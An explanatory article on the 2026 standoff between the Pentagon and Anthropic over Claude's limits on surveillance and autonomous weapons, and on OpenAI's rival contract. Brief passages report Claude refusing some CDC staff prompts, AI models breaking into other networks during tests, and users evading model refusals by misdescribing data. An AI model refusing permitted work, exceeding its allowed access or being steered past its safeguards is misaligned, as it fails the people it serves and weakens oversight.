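# Pete Hegseth's February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic and Dario Amodei's refusal

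## What did the Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about before the meeting?

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, gave the AI company Anthropic about three days to let the American military use its AI model, Claude, for anything the law permits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, publicly refused to lift two limits, which bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and engage targets without a human in the loop. Hegseth then used two statutes to declare the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers sensitive government systems. The courts have split over them. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, ruled against the government on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*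 (2026) ruled for the government on 25 September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a running summary of the case.

The Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, has used the name Department of War since an executive order of September 2025.

Before the ultimatum, the two sides had bargained over one contract clause for roughly five months. They had settled nearly everything except those two uses, and the military had worked under limits on both for as long as it had used Claude.

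### How the military came to depend on Claude

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, which lets its board weigh safety and social effects alongside profit. In March 2023 the company first released Claude, a large language model that learns patterns from large amounts of text and can answer questions, sift documents and write code. With the right tools, Claude can also carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company began preparing for government work in 2023, collecting the security approvals and partners it would need.

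US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. They first got it through other contractors, including the software company Palantir, which built Claude into the tools it supplies on classified networks. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers, again through partners' platforms. Claude Gov handles classified material that the ordinary Claude might refuse to process. Anthropic also trained it to be better at languages that matter to the agencies and at analysing cybersecurity data.

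The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest level of cloud security authorisation for unclassified government work. The following month Anthropic announced its first direct deal with the Pentagon, a two-year agreement to build prototypes, some of them tuned on the department's own data. The deal had a ceiling of $200 million, which does not show how much the Pentagon actually paid. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to several leading AI companies on 14 July, and Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI also got agreements with the same ceiling.

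In late February 2026, Claude was still the only AI model in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) listed intelligence analysis and modelling and simulation among Claude's uses. xAI had just signed a contract to bring its model, Grok, into classified settings, and the Pentagon was speeding up talks with Google and OpenAI, but none of the three had yet replaced Claude. A defence official told Axios that the department was still talking to Anthropic because "we need them and we need them now."

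### What the usage policy was

Judge Lin described three layers of protection around the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in line with human intentions. Anthropic also runs safeguards that monitor for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The third layer is a usage policy, the contract terms that bar customers from using Claude for certain things.

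On Claude Gov, almost nothing remains of the second layer. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot interrupt the model. The third layer, the terms of use, is looser than the one for commercial customers, who may not use Claude to design weapons, exploit weaknesses in computer systems or watch people without their consent. Those rules would prohibit much of what armed forces and spy agencies do every day, so Anthropic wrote separate terms for government. By January 2026 the version covering the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection.

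Two prohibitions stayed in every version, and people on both sides came to call them the red lines. The first bans the mass surveillance of Americans but not spying on foreign governments. The second, called "lethal autonomous warfare" in the court papers, bans weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. It does not cover weapons whose operator approves each strike.

The policy was only a written promise, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing against the Pentagon. Anthropic also couldn't directly see what the department did with Claude. If a Pentagon office had quietly broken either rule, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak or from the department itself. The dispute was therefore over what the Pentagon would sign, and neither side proposed adding or removing technical controls in the software.

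Government lawyers have pointed to one case, in 2025, in which Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. This is weak evidence about the two red lines, because the agency was using the commercial Claude, the refusals came from the model rather than from anyone invoking a contract, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon he knew of no case in which the usage restrictions had interfered with a military operation, and nothing in Judge Lin's order contradicts him.

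Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argues that the department raised no objection to these terms when it began using Claude Gov, and then expanded its use. The Top Secret clearance also came through while the restrictions were in force. This is good evidence that the Pentagon did not regard the restrictions as a danger, but weaker evidence that senior officials had thought about them. The terms reached the department through its contractors, who were the ones agreeing to them.

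### The demand for "all lawful uses"

By Anthropic's account, the dispute began in September 2025, when the two sides started discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform, which was meant to give some three million soldiers and civilian staff access to commercial models. The platform went live in December, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Pentagon told Anthropic that to join it, the company had to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". By the end of the year, the Pentagon wanted the clause to cover all its present and future uses of Claude, on any platform, and it sent Anthropic draft contract language to that effect.

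Anthropic was ready to drop all its restrictions on military use except the two red lines. This included commercial bans, such as the one on designing weapons, to whatever extent those still applied to the military. Amodei's reasons for keeping the red lines were that surveillance law had not caught up with AI and that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with killing.

The Pentagon's main negotiator was Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026) traced his reputation to his years as an aggressive dealmaker at Uber. He and Amodei emailed each other from 4 December 2025 until 4 March 2026, arguing over the substance and exchanging drafts. Amodei's tone was careful. On 15 January he sent Michael a detailed account of his proposed guardrails, writing that they "arise from our understanding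 of how these particular models behave" and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could take its business elsewhere, and Amodei offered more than once to help it move to another company's model if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

By the time Amodei sent that email, Hegseth had already made the clause a rule for the whole department. On 9 January the Department of War (2026) issued his memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page plan to turn the military into an "AI-first" force. Hegseth wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. He also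 addressed suppliers' terms, writing under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

The memorandum does not name Anthropic, and its rule applies to every AI supplier, but it must have made a compromise harder. Until January, Michael could in principle have agreed to an exception or two. Afterwards, any exception for Anthropic would have gone against a written order from the Secretary, and other companies could have asked for the same.

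The Pentagon had a serious argument. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and a supplier that adds its own prohibitions puts a private company's judgement on top of theirs. Michael later made this objection, complaining of conditions "that would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". A single rule would also be more practical for a department that buys from many AI companies, because planners would not have to remember which uses were allowed for each model. But neither point explains the urgency, since both prohibitions had been in force throughout and Pentagon officials were still praising Claude.

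The dispute was becoming public. In January Amodei published a long essay on subjects including surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which he called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". On 12 February he gave the *New York Times* an interview on the same theme. Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", which reporters linked to the talks with Anthropic. In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise".

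### The telephone call and the Maduro raid

As the talks deteriorated, the Pentagon widened its complaint beyond the two red lines, saying that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations as they happened. The charge rests on two incidents, and the known facts of both support less than the Pentagon claimed.

Michael wrote in a memorandum of 2 March 2026, which set out the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, that the company had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He explained the phrase in a court declaration three weeks later. At a negotiating session on 4 December 2025, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic denies ever saying that it wanted any approval role. Judge Lin read Michael's account as describing an offer to relax the company's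 usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond that policy.

The two versions may describe the same conversation. If a contract forbids a use outright, offering to consider exceptions by phone is a concession. But an officer with minutes to act would see a supplier who could refuse in the middle of a fight, so the Pentagon's objection is understandable. Even by Michael's account, though, the military would have had to call Anthropic only about the two forbidden uses.

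The second incident concerns the January 2026 raid in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The military used Claude in the operation through Palantir. The Pentagon says Anthropic later raised concerns with Palantir about that use, and Hegseth brought up the claim when he met Amodei on 24 February. According to Axios, Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised such concerns and said it had not discussed the raid with Palantir beyond routine working conversations.

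Michael gave a fuller account in a court declaration of 17 March. He said that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned the propriety of Claude's use in an operation while speaking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Judge Lin called this the "Operation Incident" and named neither the company nor the operation, but the details match the Palantir story so closely that it is almost certainly the same incident. She noted that the record did not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, thought the operation wrong or illegal, or meant something else, and that Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic had no objection.

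An executive may well have asked Palantir a question, and someone may have heard it as a reproach. The evidence doesn't support much more than that without an account from Palantir or the executive. The Pentagon's own version also gives a reason not to infer more, since Michael wrote that the terms of service "clearly permitted" the use. If he is right, the raid crossed neither red line, and Anthropic had no contractual ground for objecting even if it had wanted to. The story still did damage, because officials already worried about a supplier having views on how its product was used saw it as a preview of what the company might do in a larger war.

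The threats began to appear in the press in mid-February. On 16 February Axios quoted a Pentagon source who said the department was "close" to cutting ties with Anthropic and naming it a supply chain risk. The source said that removing Claude would be painful and that the department meant to "make sure they pay a price" for bringing things to that point. Anthropic maintains that no official had raised a supply chain concern with it before then. On 24 February Amodei was in Washington to see Hegseth.

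## What did Hegseth demand on 24 February, and what happened by the deadline?

Hegseth and Amodei met at the Pentagon for less than an hour on Tuesday 24 February. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of Claude by 5:00 p.m. on Friday. If it refused, he said, he would shut the company out of defence work or force it to supply Claude anyway. The Pentagon sent a new draft of the contract, Amodei publicly rejected it, and the negotiators kept talking almost until the deadline. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products.

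### The meeting

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended the meeting and later described it in a court declaration, which the Northern District of California treated as undisputed. The other evidence is press reports from the next day or so, nearly all based on anonymous sources. Where the accounts conflict, Heck's is safer to rely on. She worked for one side and may have left out details that embarrassed it, but the government had plenty of witnesses who could have corrected her. According to Axios, Hegseth brought Michael, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, acquisition chief Michael Duffy, spokesman Sean Parnell and Earl Matthews, the Pentagon's top lawyer.

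By Heck's account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons "understandable". According to Anthropic's complaint, he also said the department would "love" to work with the company. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would "never hold any veto power" over it. Although Hegseth was about to threaten Anthropic with a label meant for security risks, Heck declared that he said nothing about Claude being unsafe, insecure or open to tampering.

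Press accounts differ on the mood of the meeting. A senior defence official told Axios that it was "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source called it "cordial" and said nobody had raised their voice. Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *AP report*, were also told it was "cordial", and a source in Good Morning America's *Pentagon gives Anthropic ultimatum on AI technology* (2026) said "respectful". These accounts can all be true, since an official can threaten a company politely. Both sides also had reasons to slant their accounts. Pentagon officials wanted to look tough, and Anthropic, whose spokesperson said afterwards that Amodei had thanked Hegseth for his service, wanted to keep the talks going.

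Anthropic goes further in its complaint and says that officials had confirmed to the press that they meant the meeting to intimidate rather than to settle anything. It cites a senior official who told Axios the day before the meeting that this was "not a friendly meeting" and added crudely that Anthropic had to make up its mind. The remark shows that the Pentagon meant to apply pressure, but a negotiator who wants a deal may do that too.

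### The ultimatum

According to Heck, Hegseth ended by saying that if Anthropic did not agree to "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon would also stop the company from partnering with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other federal agency. Alternatively, it might invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. It would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the two restrictions. Most press reports put the deadline at 5:01, as Parnell did in public two days later.

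Anthropic also stood to lose its existing contract, the only consequence that one person close to the discussion mentioned to NPR (*Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns*, Michigan Public, 2026). That loss was probably the least serious threat to Anthropic. In *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, O'Brien and Toropin (2026) judged that the company could afford to lose a defence contract, but that the label could wreck its partnerships with other businesses. Axios reported that companies working with the Pentagon would have to certify that they did not use Claude in their workflows.

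The accounts conflict more seriously over whether Hegseth was threatening one punishment or both. Heck and Axios described the label and the DPA as alternatives. But a Pentagon official told ABC News, in the report that *Good Morning America* carried, that Hegseth had said he would use both, and officials told NPR much the same. Anthropic's complaint quotes a senior official who told NBC News after the meeting that Hegseth would make sure the DPA was invoked and "will also label Anthropic a supply chain risk". Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) paraphrases its sources as describing "a series of consequences", which fits either version.

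Heck is probably right about what Hegseth said in the room. The officials may have been describing what he planned to do, or exaggerating the threat to reporters. It would have been odd, though not quite impossible, for the military to declare Anthropic's software dangerous and then force the company to supply it. The Pentagon could have kept Claude for its own use while driving its contractors away from Anthropic, and on Friday Hegseth ordered something close to that.

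### The last written offer

On Wednesday 25 February the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called this a first step towards the designation. The Pentagon needed to know who the designation would affect, but by asking, it also warned two of the largest defence contractors that Claude might soon become a liability.

That same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Michael about a deal with OpenAI. *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, a *New York Times* reconstruction by Frenkel, Metz and Barnes that draws on a dozen people with knowledge of the negotiations, reports that the two men had a rough framework within a day. Michael therefore had a possible replacement for Claude during the last two days before the deadline, which he had lacked on Tuesday.

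Overnight the Pentagon sent Anthropic new contract language, which defence officials called their final offer. Michael described it on Thursday in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. The department would acknowledge in writing both the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and its own long-standing policies on autonomous weapons. It had also invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board. Michael called these "very good concessions".

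Anthropic replied that the draft made "virtually no progress". In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026), it said the Pentagon had paired supposed compromises with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The following evening, Amodei told CBS News that at one point in the three days the Pentagon had sent language that seemed to meet Anthropic's terms but included phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate" (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

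Even if Michael's description was accurate, Anthropic had a point, because a contract that acknowledges existing law and policy adds little to them, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies. Still, the acknowledgement might have made it harder for a later official to argue that those rules did not apply to Claude.

CBS asked Michael why the Pentagon would not write the two prohibitions into the contract. He said that law and policy already barred both uses, and that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing". He then said that the country had to be ready for what China was doing, and that the Pentagon would never promise a company in writing that it would not defend itself. These answers are hard to reconcile, because if the military had permanently ruled out both uses, the promise would hardly have restricted it. The second answer makes sense only if the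 Pentagon wanted to keep at least one of them available, most likely autonomous weapons.

### Amodei refuses

Parnell made the Pentagon's case on X on Thursday. *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) reported his post at 12:44 p.m. Eastern time. Parnell wrote that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it only wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes" and would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". He repeated the Friday deadline. ABC7 News' *Anthropic 'cannot in good conscience accede' to military use of its AI* pointed out that he mentioned only two of the consequences officials had raised on Tuesday, the end of the partnership and the supply chain label. Sources told CBS that officials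 were still considering using the DPA, but Frenkel and colleagues report that the Pentagon later dropped the idea.

Amodei published his refusal later that day, about 24 hours before the deadline, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He remained open to more talks and repeated his offer to help with a handover. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), the statement infuriated defence officials, who thought he was playing to Anthropic's employees, among others.

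That night Michael called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex" on X, and claimed that Amodei wanted "to personally control the US Military". By Friday morning Michael had softened, telling Bloomberg that "up until that deadline, I'm open to more talks", according to Quartz.

By Friday morning, more than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter urging their own leaders to insist on the same limits as Anthropic, according to *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026). "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," they wrote, arguing that this could work only if none of them knew where the others stood. More than 100 Google workers separately asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, for similar limits on military use of Google's Gemini models.

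Altman told his staff on Thursday that OpenAI would push for the same two limits, and on Friday he criticised the Pentagon's threats on CNBC. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called Anthropic's red lines "reasonable". He had run Project Maven, the Pentagon drone programme that Google staff rebelled against in 2018. Elon Musk, whose xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, wrote that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization".

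The letters showed that many people who build these systems shared Amodei's worries, but they did little to improve his bargaining position. Michael's concern was whether another company would sign, and by the time the letters circulated he already had the outline of a deal with OpenAI.

### The last afternoon

On Friday morning a deal still looked possible. Anthropic learned that Hegseth's team was ready to remove phrases such as "as appropriate", which had weakened the Pentagon's promises in earlier drafts, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which summarises reporting by the *Atlantic*. During the talks, Anthropic also rejected a proposal to keep Claude in the cloud rather than install it in autonomous weapons, because drones can connect to distant data centres over a network. By Friday afternoon, Frenkel and colleagues report, the two sides had only a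 few words about lawful surveillance left to settle.

On a call with Anthropic executives, Michael asked the company to allow the bulk collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans, such as location records and web browsing histories. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs much American spying. In return, it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data. In a post he later deleted, Michael accused Anthropic of trying to keep government employees out of public databases, and Amodei of trying to "make new law", according to Copyright Alliance's *Late Night Post Could Reflect AI's Ebbing Fortunes in the Administration*.

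Both sides' accounts suggest that the talks broke down over whether the military could use Claude to sift purchased records of Americans' movements and reading. People on both sides told the *Times* that they had been close to agreement, while Amodei said that evening that he had seen nothing that satisfied Anthropic's concerns. Both can be true, because the drafts differed by only a few words, but those words decided whether the military could use Claude this way.

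Michael asked to speak to Amodei, who was not on the call. Anthropic's executives told him that Amodei was in a meeting with his team and needed more time, but the Pentagon did not grant it.

### The two posts

Trump had told Hegseth that morning that he had a post ready, and he had already published it on Truth Social, his social media platform, while Michael was on the call. Judge Lin's order gives the time as 3:47 p.m. without naming a time zone. Anthropic's complaint gives it as 12:47 p.m. Pacific, so the order is using Eastern time. The post therefore came 74 minutes before the deadline Parnell had announced. Hegseth kept to his own timetable, posting on X at 5:14 p.m. Eastern, 13 minutes after the deadline, but Trump punished Anthropic while it still had time to agree. The negotiators kept talking after Trump's post, so they evidently thought a deal could still change something.

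Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and said the government would never do business with the company again. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He wrote that if Anthropic did not help during that period, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences".

Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He wrote that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He called the decision final, but said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the department moved to "a better and more patriotic service".

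Much of this matched what Heck had heard on Tuesday. Hegseth had threatened the label and a ban on partnerships with the Pentagon's affiliates, and Trump's order covered the other agencies. But "any commercial activity" was broader than the threat Axios had reported, which would have required contractors to show that they did not use Claude in their work. Read literally, Hegseth's words would also stop a defence contractor from renting computers to Anthropic or investing in it, and an airline that flies troops from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Cloud providers and investors were among those who contacted Anthropic to ask what the order required.

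Neither Hegseth nor Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, but Hegseth told Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and Trump threatened the company with prosecution if it was unhelpful. This was a milder form of the compulsion that officials had threatened alongside the label. Anthropic had already offered to help with a handover, so that part of the order was largely unnecessary.

Anthropic learned all of this through social media. Its reply that day, *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, said the company had heard nothing directly from the Pentagon or the White House about where the negotiations stood. Amodei told CBS that evening that he still wanted a deal and that Anthropic would go to court once it received something more formal than a tweet.

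## Why did Anthropic refuse, and how good were its reasons?

Amodei defended the two red lines on different grounds. He objected to mass surveillance of Americans even where it is legal, because Congress wrote the law before AI could do such work cheaply. On autonomous weapons, he argued only that today's models are too unreliable, and he said the limit could be lifted later. Both arguments are fairly strong, but they don't settle whether a company should impose these limits. Some critics of military AI also think the limits allow far too much.

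Before refusing, Amodei conceded in his statement of 26 February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He accepted again that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and promised to keep Claude available during a handover. He also supported lawful foreign intelligence work and listed operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing uses, so he was not objecting to war or spying as such.

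### Purchased data and surveillance law

Amodei's example was data that the government buys. Government agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, from brokers who sell data collected by apps and websites.

Each record reveals little by itself, but a phone's owner can probably be identified from records that place it at one address at night and another on weekdays. The owner's browsing history might show an interest in a disease or a strike, and records from nearby phones might show who came to the same meeting. Analysts could piece this together by hand for a few suspects, but not for millions of people. Amodei wrote that AI could do it "automatically and at massive scale".

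He was right about the law. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but it did not rule on records that the government buys from brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that buying data in bulk and analysing it with AI could amount to mass surveillance, and that no law currently prevents it. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* that intelligence agencies may also process Americans' data that they collect "incidentally".

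Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal therefore did not cover the case Anthropic feared most. The Pentagon also seems to have wanted to avoid ruling that case out. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* describes an internal memo, later leaked, in which Amodei wrote that the Pentagon offered near the end of the talks to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". This is one side's account, but it fits the *Times*'s reporting on the last phone call.

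The argument has weaknesses, though. Amodei admitted that some of this surveillance is legal, so he was asking the Pentagon to accept by contract a rule that Congress had not passed, even if, as he mentioned, members of both parties oppose the practice. He also did not say how much analysis counts as "mass", and an agency looking for foreign spies could have good reasons to search purchased records.

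### Reliability and autonomous weapons

Amodei's case against autonomous weapons was narrower. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons today, and that the guardrails such weapons would need do not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

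Anthropic has more authority here than on surveillance law because it trains and tests Claude. Judge Lin treated it as undisputed that models like Claude can act against their makers' goals, and that the risk grows when they work with little supervision. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that by September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Although those tests did not involve combat, a model that goes outside the limits of a test is poorly suited to choosing whom to kill.

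Amodei named no standard that Claude would have to meet before Anthropic lifted the ban, so the Pentagon could reasonably suspect that "not yet" meant "never". The offer of joint research, however, suggests that it didn't.

The Pentagon replied that its own policy, Directive 3000.09, already constrained such weapons. The directive dates from 2012. Its current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each strike. When the Pentagon issued the update, an official said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive requires serious testing, but it regulates the weapons that Anthropic wanted to rule out instead of banning them.

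The Pentagon's policy is also easy to change. Amodei wrote in the leaked memo that Hegseth could alter it on his own, "which is exactly what we are worried about". On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported that it had 90 days to do so. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth with concerns about any revision that cut testing short or limited commanders' ability to exercise human judgment. Hegseth had put speed first in his January memorandum, so Anthropic had good reason to want something firmer than the Pentagon's current policy, even though the order to update the directive doesn't show that the new version will be looser.

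The policy matters more because some of the technology already exists. Just Security noted in July that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, and that the military fields them as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

### Who should set the limits

Even if Anthropic was right about both uses, it may have been the wrong body to forbid them. Hegseth accused the company of seeking veto power, and Michael objected to terms stricter than the law. Thayer (2026) makes the most careful version of their argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot also expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, people accountable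 to the public should make decisions about war.

Some people who distrust the AI companies share part of this worry. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that she objects to private corporations setting guardrails in war, which she considers a state's obligation (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

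Anthropic's defenders reply that a seller may decline a buyer's terms. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. In his second statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) added on 5 March that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. A veto would have let Anthropic stop something the Pentagon had decided to do, but Anthropic could only refuse to sell Claude for that purpose.

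Thayer's point about embedding still has some merit. Until another company's model could replace Claude on classified networks, Anthropic's refusal limited what the military could do with AI. But the Pentagon asked for new terms; Anthropic had not added its conditions after the Pentagon came to depend on Claude.

The argument that accountable officials should decide is also weaker than it sounds for these two uses. Agencies can buy Americans' data because no statute stops them, and the main limits on autonomous weapons come from a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress. In practice, "all lawful uses" would leave much of the decision to Hegseth. He answers to an elected president, but a law would provide stronger democratic control.

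Amodei does not claim that companies should have this power either. "I'm scared of companies having it, but I'm also scared of government having it," he said in a June interview for Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*. He called for basic regulation instead. Until Congress passes it, either the Pentagon or its suppliers will set the limits.

### What OpenAI accepted

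OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused and tried to protect similar limits in other ways. On 28 February, the day after the deadline, it published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI still claimed three red lines, against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It said the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

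The contract language on weapons adds little to existing rules. It stops the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve each strike, the clause may not cover the weapons that worried Anthropic. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. But in the published text, only Directive 3000.09 has a version date, and that dated citation appears in a sentence about testing.

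The original surveillance clause in OpenAI's deal protected only Americans' "private information". According to Axios, that left open the use of location, browsing and financial records bought from brokers, the issue that had divided Anthropic and the Pentagon on Friday afternoon. After a public backlash, Altman went back to Michael to rework the deal and admitted that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI's amendment, announced on Monday 2 March, bars deliberate monitoring of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. On this point OpenAI's limit was stricter than Anthropic's, since Anthropic had been willing to let the NSA use Claude on some classified material.

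The Pentagon made that promise to OpenAI on Monday, and it is hard to see why it could not have made a similar one to Anthropic on Friday. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance'", and blamed Anthropic's "personal vendettas". Personal hostility on both sides probably played a part. But OpenAI's clause covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, and lawyers and OpenAI employees worried that the Pentagon could still collect Americans' data without technically intending to, according to The Decoder's summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

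OpenAI's better argument is about enforcement. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that it controls, and its own security-cleared staff are involved. OpenAI criticised other companies for relying mainly on usage policies, which fairly described Anthropic's position.

Amodei responded in the leaked memo, which he wrote to more than 2,000 employees on 27 February, within hours of the posts by Trump and Hegseth and the announcement of OpenAI's deal. He called safeguards like OpenAI's "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model cannot tell whether a human will approve a strike or whether the data in front of it came from Americans, and that a user can often get past its refusals by misdescribing the data. The technical point is sound, but it also weakens Anthropic's case, because an official willing to lie to a model might well break a written promise that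 the supplier cannot monitor. A clear prohibition mainly restrains honest officials and their lawyers, who would know that they were breaking it. Filters might catch some of the others, so a contract with both would have been stronger than a contract with only one.

The rest of the memo was angrier. Amodei called some of OpenAI's and the Pentagon's public claims "straight up lies" and OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch". He wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". *The Information* published the memo on 4 March, and even people who had sided with Anthropic criticised it. Critics noted that many of the OpenAI employees he was insulting had signed letters supporting Anthropic's red lines. The next day Amodei apologised for the tone and said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views".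 He did not withdraw any specific criticism of the OpenAI deal.

In September The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, published its findings from more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents. The OpenAI amendment of 27 February provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so readers cannot use the documents to check OpenAI's account of how much control it kept.

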